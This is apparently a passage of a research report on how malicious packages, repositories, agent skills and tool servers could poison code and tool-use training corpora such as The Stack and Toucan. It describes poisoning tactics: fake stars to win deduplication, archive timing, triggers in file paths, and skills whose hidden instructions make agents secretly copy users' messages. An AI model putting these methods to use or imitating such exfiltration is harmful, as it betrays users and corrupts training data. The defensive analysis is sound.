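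Duan and colleagues observed that malicious packages with more downloads tended to persist for fewer days, and they suggested that larger user bases were the reason. The litellm attack fits this pattern, since PyPI received 13 user reports within two and a half hours. But the tendency isn't reliable. indexed-btree had millions of downloads during its roughly three months on npm, and Guo and colleagues found that a malicious PyPI package called request, one letter short of the popular requests library, had about six million downloads before it was discovered. Automated build systems download the same packages repeatedly, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that many people have looked at the code.

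Some attackers accept fewer downloads so that their malware stays hidden longer. Duan and colleagues describe attackers who took over a maintainer's account and added their payload to an older version of the package instead of the newest. Fewer people install old versions, and Duan and colleagues suspect that the people who do are less attentive to security.

A poisoner loses much less by staying obscure. A crawler that works through a list of packages or repositories collects an obscure one as readily as a popular one, although popularity can help later, when a corpus builder decides which of several near-identical files to keep. The two-hour window for litellm is therefore a poor guide to how long a poisoned package would last. The jeilyfish package is probably a closer comparison. It stayed up for a year even though its code downloaded a malicious script from the internet, which a poisoned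 sample wouldn't need to do.

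## Malicious code on GitHub and copies that survive takedown

Code corpora come mainly from public repositories, so a package's removal from a registry is weak evidence that its code won't reach a training set. The repository behind the package may stay online, and some malware on GitHub never enters a registry.

GitHub can also take much longer to act on a report than PyPI, which usually needs less than a day. In *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, Orchid (2026) describes finding copies of two real projects, one of them Orchid's own. Each copy had the original's name, description and full commit history, plus a link in the README to a zip archive. Every few hours the operator deleted the latest commit and pushed an identical one, presumably to make the repository look recently updated. Orchid reported both copies to GitHub, heard nothing for two weeks, and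 got an email a month after that confirming their removal.

Two reports are too few to establish GitHub's usual response time. But Orchid wrote a script to search for the same pattern and found 10,000 such repositories, so GitHub had evidently missed many. These repositories would do little harm as training data, since the code is copied unchanged and the malware is in the archive. A poisoner could use the same method but change the code instead.

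### Stars for sale

GitHub users can star a repository to bookmark it or show approval. Dataset builders use star counts as a rough sign of quality. Lozhkov and colleagues, for example, used them to choose between near-identical files.

People also buy stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looks for purchased stars in GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity covering 331 million repositories and 326 million stars. The paper's program, StarScout, searches for two patterns.

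One sign of fake stars is an account that stars a single repository and then does almost nothing else. Some real people do this too, so StarScout counts such stars only when a repository has at least 50 of them. It uses 50 because sellers often set that as their minimum order.

The other pattern is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time. StarScout looks for at least $n$ accounts and $m$ repositories such that each repository received stars from at least $\rho n$ of the accounts within a period of length $\Delta t$. For example, with three accounts, three repositories and $\rho n = 2$, each repository needs stars from at least two of the three accounts within some 30-day period if $\Delta t$ is 30 days. The periods can differ between repositories, so a seller can't avoid detection just by serving customers in different months. An exhaustive search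 would take too long, so StarScout starts from individual repositories and expands a group around each, using an algorithm Facebook deployed against fake likes.

A further step deals with popular repositories that have a few fake stars. He et al. infer that fake accounts star well-known projects to look normal, so these projects' owners probably didn't buy the stars.

StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns from July 2019 to December 2024. The numbers surged in 2024. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived phishing repositories that contained malware. One repository's README describes a blockchain application, but its code steals cryptocurrency, and at least 109 of its 111 stars appear to be fake.

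Up to 90% of the repositories and accounts that StarScout flagged had since disappeared, 16 times the rate for random ones, which is good evidence that StarScout mostly finds real abuse. It found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that others had already confirmed, so it probably misses some. For training data, though, the deletion rate matters less than whether an archive copied the repositories before they were deleted.

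Fake stars weaken the protection from deduplication. Suppose a genuine project has 30 stars. An attacker copies it, changes a few lines in one long file, and buys 50 stars. The two versions of the file are similar enough to count as duplicates, so a dataset builder who prefers the more popular repository keeps the attacker's version. Doing this to a project with 20,000 stars would be expensive and conspicuous, so small projects are more exposed.

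He and colleagues also found that fake stars attract real attention for less than two months and are a liability after that. This should discourage a company that wants users, but not a poisoner, who only needs the star count to be high when the builder collects the data.

### Malware pushed into other people's projects

The operators of PolinRider, the North Korea-linked campaign, put their code in repositories that other people have built up, so they don't need to buy stars. They infect a developer's computer, often through a fake job interview with a take-home coding test. According to The Hacker News, they then steal the developer's GitHub tokens and force-push malicious commits to repositories the developer can modify. A force-push replaces a branch's published history with a different one.

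The malware rewrites the developer's existing commits but keeps their author, message and date, as ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) explains. Someone reading the commit list sees nothing new. A dataset builder who trusted code because its commits were several years old would also accept the altered files.

OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March* (2026) gives the most detailed counts. The figure of over 7,600 comes from a different company, Apiiro. SafeDep, another security company, counted only repositories with a newer version of the malware written in Python.

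| Count, 2026 | Counted by | Repositories | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 8 | OpenSourceMalware | 675 | 352 |
| April 11 | OpenSourceMalware | 1,951 | 1,047 |
| July 9 | OpenSourceMalware | 4,367 | 2,152 |
| November | Apiiro | 7,609 | 2,330 |
| November | SafeDep (Python version only) | 375 | 260 |

Apiiro also found that the attackers hit 2,040 repositories between October 27 and November 6, or about 185 a day. The rise from 4,367 to 7,609 isn't a reliable measure of growth, since the two companies may have searched differently.

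OpenSourceMalware thinks its counts are too low because GitHub limits how many search results it returns, search indexes lag, and owners delete repositories or make them private. Some infections are also outside the default branch. These would matter to a developer who used the branch, but a corpus built from main branches, such as The Stack v2, would not include them.

The totals are cumulative, so they don't show how many repositories were infected at any one time, which is what a crawler would encounter. Only two of the 2,417 repositories that OpenSourceMalware found in its July search were also in its April set. Owners may have cleaned up most of the April repositories by then, or the July search may have covered different repositories.

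Maintainers can miss part of the malware when they clean up a compromised repository. OpenSourceMalware reports that in March the attackers compromised the GitHub account and computer of the maintainer of fetch-page-assets, a small npm package. He noticed a problem and removed the visible part, but the file that launched the malware stayed in his repository.

Researchers have repeatedly moved the campaign's start date back. In July, Socket dated it to December 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Target Open Source Developers in Supply Chain Attacks*. The Hacker News now reports signs of activity from February 2025. ThreatRoundup says that the earlier traces are npm activity and blockchain records, so they don't establish that poisoned GitHub repositories went unnoticed for a year.

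A corpus builder's filters might catch much of this malware. In July, OpenSourceMalware found 94% of the newly discovered infections in configuration files, where attackers had added obfuscated JavaScript. Most of these were files that web projects copy from a template and people rarely read. Putting 5,000 characters of code on one line of a ten-line file would raise the average line length to over 500 characters, far above The Stack v2's limit for most languages. Another 142 repositories had the code in a fake font file, which someone collecting source code would probably skip.

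The Python version has a better chance. It is 58 lines long, uses only Python's standard library, and hides in a small utilities folder or in conftest.py, a file that the testing tool pytest runs automatically. It contains little that is obviously harmful because it fetches its instructions from an Ethereum transaction. SafeDep found no evidence that anyone had distributed it through PyPI or npm, so no registry takedown would have affected it.

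For a training set, the attackers' access is more worrying than their payload. Someone with the same stolen tokens could instead publish a few readable lines of insecure code under the name of a developer with a ten-year record.

Other attackers have gained similar access. *ForceMemo* (Sharma, 2026) reports a campaign that took over hundreds of GitHub accounts and force-pushed the same malware into hundreds of Python repositories, starting on March 8, 2026. In May, the Megalodon attack hit about 15 repositories a minute, based on the figures in Hackread's *5,561 GitHub Repositories Hit by Megalodon Supply Chain Attack in Six Hours*. Its operators mostly targeted the files that set which programs GitHub runs when a project changes. They committed under names such as build-bot so that their changes looked like routine automation.

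### Go modules that outlived their repositories

A study of the Go programming language best measures what happens to copies after GitHub removes the original. Go packages come in modules, which developers usually import by repository address, often on GitHub. Downloads normally go through a Google-run proxy, which saves a copy of each version and keeps serving it so that old projects still build. A public index lists new versions as they reach the proxy.

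*Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) measured one campaign in this system. The attackers copied legitimate modules, added code that downloads and runs a program as soon as another program imports the module, and republished them from their own accounts. They also gave some of the copies fake stars.

In one of their two searches for the modules, Bae and Yagemann searched GitHub itself between March and June 2025, starting from a complaint on Reddit. They looked for suspicious commands, then checked which accounts had starred the malicious repositories and what else those accounts had starred. They found 2,113 malicious repositories.

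They also searched 12,304,230 entries in the index, dated from July 2024 to mid-July 2025. Merging repeated entries left 573,113. They kept only modules that shared a name with a module from another owner and first appeared on or after March 1, 2025, which left 60,232 candidates. For each one, a program reassembled any commands that the module's author had split into fragments, and flagged the module if it downloaded and ran something. The program flagged 2,297. Eight were legitimate installers for tools such as Docker and Homebrew, leaving 2,289 malicious versions.

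This number doesn't estimate how much malware the 12.3 million entries contain, because Bae and Yagemann scanned only the 60,232 candidates and their program detects only this campaign's technique. The program would have missed a poisoned sample that downloads nothing.

Only 390 items appeared in both sets. The GitHub search missed 1,899 of the 2,289 malicious versions from the index (83.0%), and 1,723 of the 2,113 repositories (about 82%) weren't among those versions. Bae and Yagemann interpret the repositories missing from the index as ones that never reached the proxy. A corpus builder who collects from GitHub could still pick them up, so a blocklist based only on the index would leave most of the known repositories in place.

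To measure persistence, they checked three times:

| When | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Whether the 2,113 repositories were still on GitHub | 598 (28.3%) were gone |
| July 2025 | Whether they could download the index candidates from the proxy | The proxy supplied all but nine of the malicious versions whose repositories were gone in August |
| August 2025 | Whether the repositories behind the 2,289 versions were still on GitHub | 1,586 (69.3%) were gone |

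The proxy had supplied 1,577 of those 1,586 versions, or 99.4%. The downloads came before the August check, so 99.4% is not the share of the malware that survived takedown. If GitHub deleted a repository on August 1, its module counts toward the 99.4% even though Bae and Yagemann downloaded it while the repository was still online.

Of the 390 items in both sets, 74 had already disappeared from GitHub in June, and the proxy still supplied all 74 in July. Only these 74 show that copies remained available after their repositories vanished, because only they were known to be gone before the proxy was checked. A proxy that dropped modules whenever their repositories disappeared would not have produced this result. The 74 cases aren't really independent, because they come from one campaign and one proxy. If they were, a run of 74 without a failure would mean, with 95% confidence, that the failure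 rate was below about 4%.

It isn't clear how long the copies lasted, because Bae and Yagemann didn't systematically check the proxy again after August. After they reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 repositories and the Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions. So proxy copies can be removed, but someone has to find and report them separately from the repositories.

The same data give a rough idea of how long malicious repositories last on GitHub. The campaign came in two main waves, in March and May 2025, and 703 of the 2,289 versions (31%) still had a repository online in August. That share was 71% for the versions that the GitHub search had also found and 22% for the rest. One explanation is that the search could only find repositories that were online at the time, so those that vanished within days are nearly all in the second group. The same bias makes registry lifetimes hard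 to estimate. The stars may also have helped some repositories in the first group survive.

The Stack v2's code didn't come from the Go proxy, so these results don't measure how much malware reached that corpus. But like the PyPI mirrors that kept deleted packages, they confirm that services built to preserve old versions tend to preserve malicious ones too.

### What source archives keep

Software Heritage, the archive that supplied The Stack v2's source files, exists to preserve code that might disappear elsewhere. Each time it visits a repository, it records the date and the state of the branches and stores any files and commits it doesn't already have. It keeps everything from earlier visits even if the repository later disappears from GitHub or the owner force-pushes a new history.

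A corpus that uses the latest archived state of each repository can therefore include malware from a repository that GitHub deleted, but omit malware that an owner removed from a genuine project. Suppose the archive visits on March 20 and August 1, and someone builds a corpus in September. If an attacker puts their own repository online on March 1 and GitHub deletes it on April 5, it is gone by the August visit. The March 20 copy is still the latest, so the malicious file enters the corpus. If an attacker instead infects a genuine project on March 1 and its owner cleans it on April 5, the August visit records the clean version, so the malicious file stays out.

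Takedown can therefore be less effective than repair. After a takedown, the malicious version remains the archive's latest copy of the repository, whereas a repaired version replaces it at the archive's next visit. A dataset builder could drop every repository that no longer exists on GitHub. This would discard some good code from people who had closed their accounts, but perhaps not very much, because the comparison by He and colleagues implies that only about 6% of random repositories and accounts had disappeared.

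The archive's visits to a repository can be days or months apart, because it gives priority to repositories that have changed since its last visit. The copies that Orchid reported were online for at least six weeks, long enough for any archive that visits every six weeks to collect them. Pushing a new commit every few hours might have brought a visit sooner. An archive that relied on scheduled visits would usually miss malware that was online for only a day.

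An attacker doesn't have to wait for a scheduled visit, though, because anyone can ask Software Heritage to archive a particular repository through its public Save Code Now service. Someone who expects a corpus builder to use the archive could publish a repository, request a visit, and delete the repository as soon as the archive has a copy. The exposure window hardly matters in such an attack, because the attacker chooses when the copying happens. The requests are public, so a suspicious builder can check them, but researchers also routinely use the service to preserve their own code.

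Removing material from the Software Heritage archive is much harder. The archive considers requests individually and removes material only in exceptional cases, mainly after legal complaints about issues like copyright or personal data. When GitHub takes something down, the archive doesn't automatically remove its copy.

A maintainer who discovers a malicious commit may force-push a clean history over it, but Brizinov, in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, found that GitHub keeps the replaced commits, apparently forever. Brizinov used GH Archive to locate such commits going back to 2020 and found enough leaked passwords and keys in them to earn $25,000 in bug bounties. A training dataset built only from the current files on each main branch won't include these commits, but a dataset of code changes built from GH Archive's event records might include a malicious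 commit that the maintainer had replaced.

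## What audits of code training sets have found

An archive may keep a malicious file indefinitely, but dataset builders discard most of what an archive holds. According to Hugging Face, The Stack v2 shrank from 67.5 terabytes of collected code to a 2-terabyte training set. Lozhkov and colleagues describe the steps in between, so readers can work out what a planted file would have needed to get through them.

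### Getting a file into The Stack v2

| Step | What the builders did | What a planted file needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Took the main branch of each GitHub repository from the archive's September 2023 edition | To be in the repository at the archive's last visit |
| Licence | Dropped files with copyleft or commercial licences | A permissive licence or none |
| File type | Dropped 130 file extensions and 39 languages after people had looked at samples | An ordinary extension |
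| Quality | Dropped most files with very long lines or an encoded string of over 1,024 characters | Normal lines and no large encoded payload |
| Duplicates | Kept one file from each group of near-copies | To be distinctive, or to have the most stars |
| Personal information | Replaced names, email addresses, keys and passwords | A trigger that isn't one of these |
| Benchmarks | Dropped files with questions or answers from common coding tests | No such text |
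| Malware | Dropped files that matched known malware | No match |
| Opt-outs | Dropped repositories whose owners objected | An owner who didn't object |

The fish-naming programs would probably have passed every step, as long as they differed enough from one another. They are short and tidy, and a comment about tide tables isn't personal information.

Much of what the builders discarded was web pages and data files, so the drop in volume makes the filters look stricter than they were. Only 6% of the HTML files left after deduplication reached the training set for StarCoder2-15B, the largest model the builders trained on the corpus. The share was 61% for JavaScript, which the builders cut to 200 gigabytes to balance the languages, and 99% for Python.

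The three StarCoder2 models went through their data between 4.5 and 5.3 times, so they trained on each file more than once. Half the time, the builders put the repository's name and file paths in front of its code. An attacker chooses both, so either could serve as a trigger if a coding assistant later includes it in its prompts.

Documentation went through fewer checks. The builders removed duplicates and some personal information, but they didn't scan it for malware or apply opt-outs. They took registry documentation only for popular libraries, so an attacker would have had to take over one of those packages or its website. The attacker could then have added an instruction to the installation guide to switch off certificate checks. No malware scanner would flag that instruction, and a model might learn to repeat it. Documentation made up only 1.6 billion of the 913 billion distinct tokens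 in the largest training set, though.

### What the malware scan removed

The builders scanned source code, pull requests, notebooks and issues with ClamAV, a free antivirus program that compares files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. They added unofficial signatures published by SaneSecurity, except those with a high risk of false alarms. They removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

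Judging by the signature names, many of these files had little in common with registry malware. The most frequent signature, BadVBS, matched 11,876 files. Its name suggests malicious VBScript, a Windows scripting language, but only 7,947 of all the flagged files were VBScript, so at least 3,900 of the matches were in other kinds of file, such as web pages. Some Windows viruses add VBScript to every HTML file on an infected computer, so some of these may be ordinary pages whose owners uploaded them without noticing the infection. Of the other nine signatures in the top ten, five have names ending in JsHeur, presumably for suspicious-looking JavaScript, and two are for spam.

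ClamAV flagged 13,281 text files, 11,336 HTML files and 10,210 JavaScript files, the three largest groups. Python isn't among the ten most common languages in the flagged files. The tenth, JSON, had 547 files, so ClamAV flagged at most 547 Python files in a corpus that had about 57 million of them after deduplication.

Either GitHub had very little Python malware or ClamAV didn't recognize it. The second is more likely because VirusTotal, whose scanners include ClamAV, missed more than half of the malicious PyPI packages that Guo and colleagues tested. ClamAV alone would presumably have missed even more, although the extra signatures may have helped.

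The scan may also have flagged malware that researchers keep on GitHub for study. Lozhkov and colleagues don't separate those files from live attacks, so the total of 59,442 files doesn't show how many were meant to harm anyone.

The first version of The Stack had far fewer detections. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) reports that a detection tool on Hugging Face flagged 654 files as unsafe and that the community removed them before the release of The Stack v1.2. (It is a coincidence that the later scan covered 654 million files.) That version had at least 181 million files after deduplication, so the tool flagged no more than about 4 files per million, compared with 91 per million in The Stack v2. The difference probably comes from the scanners rather than from a 25-fold increase in malware on GitHub in a year or so, so neither rate is a good estimate of how much malware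 the corpus contained.

The project did not release the code it identified as malicious. This was a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders can't easily check the detections or count the false alarms.

A more basic limitation of signature scans for detecting poisoning is that they match only known malware, so they would miss code that leaves out a password check. Human reviewers wouldn't necessarily do better. For the first StarCoder model, volunteers looked at 50 to 100 files per file extension to confirm that they seemed to be normal code written by people, and a careful poisoner's files would pass that review.

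Random checks are also very unlikely to find a poisoned file. In experiments, as few as 250 documents have been enough to install a backdoor. If 250 of the 654 million files were poisoned, a reviewer who read 10,000 random files would have about a 0.4% chance of seeing any of them.

### Vulnerable code that somebody had already fixed

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for files in The Stack v2 that someone had since changed in any public project. They used the hashes that Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, computes for each version of a file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed only from the file's contents, so identical files have the same hash in every repository.

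They looked up each hash in World of Code, a research collection of more than 26 billion file versions from nearly all public repositories. For each version, the collection lists the commits that replaced it with a newer one. Suppose a student copies an image parser into a class project, and the parser's maintainer later fixes a security hole in the original. The student's copy has the same hash as the maintainer's old version, so the lookup finds the fixed version even though nobody has changed the student's repository.

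Jahanshahi and Mockus searched commit messages to find out why files had changed. They counted a change as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "fix" or "bug", and as a repair of a known vulnerability if it contained a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. They estimated most of the shares from a random sample of 1 in 128 files.

| | Larger set (583 million files) | Cleaned set (87 million files) |
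|---|---|---|
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Files that nobody ever modified | 58% | 53% |
| Bug fixes, as a share of files with newer versions | 17.3% | 14.4% |

The check for known vulnerabilities covered the whole cleaned set, which contained 19,944 files that had been changed in a commit naming a CVE. Those commits named 6,947 different CVEs.

Many of these files were probably there because they were copies in repositories whose owners never adopted the fix. Slow archiving wasn't the main reason, since the median date of the newer versions was June 2020, more than three years before the September 2023 edition of the archive.

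The vulnerability count is approximate. When Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 of the supposed bug fixes by hand, three weren't clearly fixes. A commit that repairs a vulnerability may also change tests or documentation, and the method counts every file in the commit. In their sample from the larger set, 845 commits naming a CVE changed 20,765 files, or about 25 each. The cleaned set averaged fewer than two files per commit, so its figures are more believable. The method also misses any repair whose commit message doesn't mention a CVE. Jahanshahi and Mockus also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these files make models write vulnerable code.

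The audit shows that insecure code is common in a carefully filtered corpus. A few hundred files with planted security holes would be hard to distinguish from thousands with accidental ones. The planted files might also have less effect than in a clean corpus, unless they shared a trigger that the other files lacked.

Jahanshahi and Mockus interpret the lack of changes to most files as a sign that few people use them, and recommend giving more weight to revised code. This might improve quality, but it would be a weak defence against poisoning, because an attacker can publish a file and revise it a few times, and the PolinRider attackers put malware into other people's commit histories.

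Hashes could also help with cleaning up after an attack, because someone who has a malicious file could use its hash to find every exact copy in a corpus. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the documentation for the newest version of the corpus, describes a raw edition that stores each distinct file once and lists all the repositories that contain it. Searching by repository would be less reliable. About 15% of the files in Jahanshahi and Mockus's larger set had spread to more than one project, and for two thirds of those, The Stack v2 named a different project from the earliest one they could find. But hash matching misses a copy if an attacker has changed even one character, and it can't find a malicious file that nobody has identified.

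### Old snapshots in new models

Some models from October 2026 still train on code collected years ago by BigCode, the open collaboration behind the first two versions of The Stack. *AutoIndexer* (2026) takes a quarter of the data for one training stage from StarCoderData, which comes from The Stack v1.2. *UltraBERT* (2026) takes 14% of its training tokens from Stack-Edu, a selection of educational code from The Stack v2.

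*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model that got about 65% of its training text from code and technical material, much of it from The Stack. The developers had planned on 23%, but their smaller datasets ran out and the training program filled the gap from the larger ones. A poisoned sample in a large corpus can therefore have more influence than the planned mixture suggests.

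Other models use the same sources in smaller amounts. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives code shares for two open models, 12% for SmolLM3 and about 6% for Marin, and cites the papers behind The Stack v2 and StarCoder for their code. The nine training mixtures in *The Magic Correlations* (2026) contain 25–45% code, all from StarCoder's data or The Stack v2.

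Most of these are small or experimental models, so they are better evidence about researchers' habits than about commercial products. But *Fresh Data for Coding Models* names Nvidia and JetBrains among the companies that trained on earlier versions of The Stack, and the 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls The Stack v2 "the current industry standard".

The Stack v1 contains code up to 2022, so new models could still be trained on a file in it four years later, even if researchers had long since identified that file as malicious.

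BigCode planned to update The Stack about every three months and remove both opted-out code and anything flagged as malicious, according to The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice. The *Terms of Use for The Stack* require users to move to the newest usable version. But the version history in *The Stack* goes directly from v1.2, which honoured opt-out requests up to February 2023, to v1.3, which honoured requests up to July 2026.

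Version 1.3 also dropped repositories whose owners no longer have GitHub accounts. This should remove many repositories from attackers whose accounts GitHub has closed, but not copies of their code in other people's repositories. BigCode removed 1,561 repositories from The Stack v2 after opt-out requests from 91 users and organizations, but as Li and colleagues point out about the earlier version, a request covers only particular repositories and misses copies elsewhere.

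Updating the original dataset doesn't change other people's copies of it. Leaked passwords and access keys are good for tracing these copies because each one is unique. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, searched the public datasets on Hugging Face and found 221,303 credentials that still worked. The Stack and its derivatives contained 51,571 of them. About 44% of the working credentials were in more than one dataset, and one key, which somebody had pasted into a chatbot conversation, was in 1,131. Ayrey's company makes the scanning software, but it tested every credential it counted, so the total is fairly convincing.

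A poisoned sample could spread through the same copies, and no automatic test would confirm that it was poisoned. The leaked credentials included 223 GitHub tokens with full write access to repositories and 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access, and attackers could also use some of these to alter datasets directly.

Newer corpora don't necessarily have better malware checks. On the published evidence, The Stack v3 had less protection against known malware than its predecessor. Hugging Face released it in 2026 from a direct crawl of GitHub that ended on August 7, 2025. The detailed list of cleaning steps, from licence detection to the removal of personal information, doesn't include a malware scan, though somebody may have run one without documenting it. Hugging Face warns that the dataset may contain malicious code.

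Deduplication also removes less than it used to. It cut The Stack v2 by 52% in volume but The Stack v3 by only 13%. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* attributes part of the difference to a bug that made The Stack v2 discard more files than its builders intended. Fixing the bug preserves useful code, but it also makes planted files less likely to be removed by accident.

The crawler could have collected some of the malicious Go modules that Bae and Yagemann studied. It looked for every repository in GitHub's public activity records, and nearly a third of the malicious versions still had a repository online in August 2025, the month the crawl ended. Deduplication may have removed much of their code because the attackers had copied legitimate modules, although fake stars could have kept some files from being removed. Researchers could check by searching the corpus for the repositories' names.

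Some companies build their own code training sets. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of permissively licensed files from public repositories, code from web pages, and synthetic code. Its account of these sources covers licences and duplicates but doesn't mention malware.

Closed laboratories disclose much less. In 2024 Lozhkov and colleagues noted that OpenAI and Google sold access to GPT-4 and Gemini without revealing how they developed them, and that the developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder released their models but not the training data. Two years later, Ayrey couldn't check ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama for leaked credentials because their developers still keep the data private. Outsiders also can't check whether these companies filter their code more thoroughly than BigCode did, or whether they use some of the same old snapshots.

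## Malicious skills and tool servers in agent marketplaces

Tool-use training data, unlike code, comes from recordings of models using strangers' tools. The Toucan paper describes each step from marketplace listing to finished dataset, which contains 1.5 million of these recordings.

### From server listings to trajectories

For *TOUCAN* (2025), Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues collected descriptions of about 2,800 MCP servers in June 2025 from GitHub and Smithery, a marketplace that also hosts servers. They kept the 871 servers that they could reach over the internet and use without outside credentials such as API keys. They then tried the tools on test questions and dropped servers whose tools failed, which left 495.

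Next, five language models read the tool descriptions and wrote tasks that required those tools. In the third stage, one of the five, Kimi-K2, scored the tasks for qualities such as clarity, realism and how easily someone could verify the answer. In the fourth stage, three models attempted the tasks with the real tools while a program recorded every step. Finally, the builders dropped runs with failed connections, tool errors or local file paths, and a model scored the rest for completeness and conciseness.

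The server filters test whether tools work, and the scores measure the quality of tasks and answers, but no stage checks whether a tool is malicious. Suppose a currency converter's description tells the model to include the user's whole conversation in every request, "for accuracy". If the converter works, the tasks are realistic and the answers are correct, the trajectory would probably score well, and a model trained on it would learn to send private text to the converter.

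Some of the rules might help by accident. The one against local file paths would remove a run in which a tool had led the model to open a password file. The conciseness score would penalize needless steps, but a low score doesn't necessarily exclude a trajectory. One example record printed by Xu and colleagues scored 2 out of 5 for completeness, though they used only about 119,000 high-scoring trajectories for their own fine-tuning.

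The rule about credentials may have made an attacker's job easier, because it excluded servers for established services such as Notion and GitHub but kept small personal projects. The builders chose 25 servers by hand for more complex tasks, and one of these, a weather service, came from a repository called "deneme", Turkish for "trial".

A server that gets into the dataset can affect many training examples. Toucan has an average of about 3,100 trajectories for each of its 495 servers, and the fine-tuning subset has an average of about 240 per server. Individual servers may have more or fewer, and many tasks involve several servers. The builders also used Smithery's usage counts when choosing servers for tasks, so an attacker who inflated a server's count might have got it into more tasks.

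Outsiders would struggle to check remote tool servers. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers and reached 76. Of the 56 reached on Smithery, 53 required a login and the other three failed to connect properly. Sohail could inspect the tools of only seven servers, all from another registry. A scanner rated all seven safe, but that sample is too small to show much about the rest. Dataset builders can presumably log in like any other user, so the login requirement hinders auditors more than builders.

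### Counting malicious skills

Most of the evidence about malicious listings comes from agent skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two marketplaces that index skills on GitHub. A scan for suspicious code and instructions flagged 4,287. The researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys, and 762 behaved suspiciously. After reviewing those by hand, they confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills collected.

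The true share of malicious skills is higher, because each test stopped after a minute and nobody ran the 94,093 skills that the first scan had passed. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they hadn't confirmed as malicious. They judged 1.9% to be attacks that the test had missed, which would raise the overall share to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% contained triggers that the test hadn't set off. If all of those skills were malicious, the overall share would be about 4%, but containing such a trigger doesn't prove that a skill is malicious.

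In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984 on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. That is 1.9%, about 12 times the share that Liu and colleagues found. They used a historical copy of ClawHub that included skills since removed, and they counted a skill again if someone republished it under a new name or account. They did not have time to review every skill their scanners flagged, so 76 is still an undercount.

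Later studies relied on automated verdicts. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *ClawHub Security Signals* that ClawHub's review system classified 206 of 67,453 public skills as malicious at the end of May 2026. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 listings on skillsmp and ClawHub that summer and classified 132 as suspicious and 206 as malicious, coincidentally the same number as in the ClawHub study. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which can have legitimate uses.

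| Study | Basis for the verdict | Skills | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Test runs and human review | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub's automated review | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Scanners and human review | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Scores from language models | 6,309 | 206 | 3.3% |

Counts differ even for the same marketplace. Koc and colleagues cite a Koi Research audit that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%. The decline from 12% to 0.3% isn't good evidence that ClawHub became safer, because the methods differ and a few bulk uploaders can change the share a lot.

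*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged much higher shares of skills: 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The researchers compared flagged skills with the GitHub projects they came from, and only 15 of 2,887 skill-repository pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious, so most of the flags were probably false alarms. But the comparison treats a skill as safer when it fits its project, so a malicious skill might pass if an attacker built a convincing project around it.

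### Hidden instructions and bulk uploads

Attackers mostly hide malicious behaviour in ordinary language. Liu and colleagues identified 632 vulnerabilities in their 157 skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md, the instruction file the agent reads. Only 15 skills used obfuscated code, but 115 did things a user couldn't have guessed from the documentation, such as contacting an undisclosed server.

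One email skill instructed the agent to copy every message to an attacker without telling the user. Another was a near-exact copy of a genuine presentation skill, with three extra lines that sent the user's files to an attacker under the pretext of a backup. Two skills did nothing until triggered by a codeword.

Malicious instructions endanger tool-use data more than malicious code does. A trajectory recorded with the email skill could show a capable model secretly copying messages, and a malware scanner would find no malicious code in it.

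Other attackers don't try to hide. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 82 skills that concealed a malicious payload inside something useful, but many others it flagged openly used words like "stealer".

A few uploaders account for most of the known malicious skills. One actor made 85 of the 157 that Liu and colleagues confirmed, each imitating a different brand and all sharing 26 identical lines. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues traced more than 40 skills with the same pattern to one party. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. 86.3% contained instructions for the agent to install a fake prerequisite.

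Some attackers apparently reuse code from package registries. Guo, Jia and colleagues found a PyPI package and a calculator skill whose code for giving an attacker remote control of a computer was functionally identical except for the attacker's address.

As with packages, the number of malicious skills overstates their variety. If a corpus builder collected the skill files, deduplication would probably merge many of the 85 brand imitations. It might not merge trajectories of agents using those skills, because a task about a music service would look quite different from one about signing contracts.

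### Scanners that flag different skills

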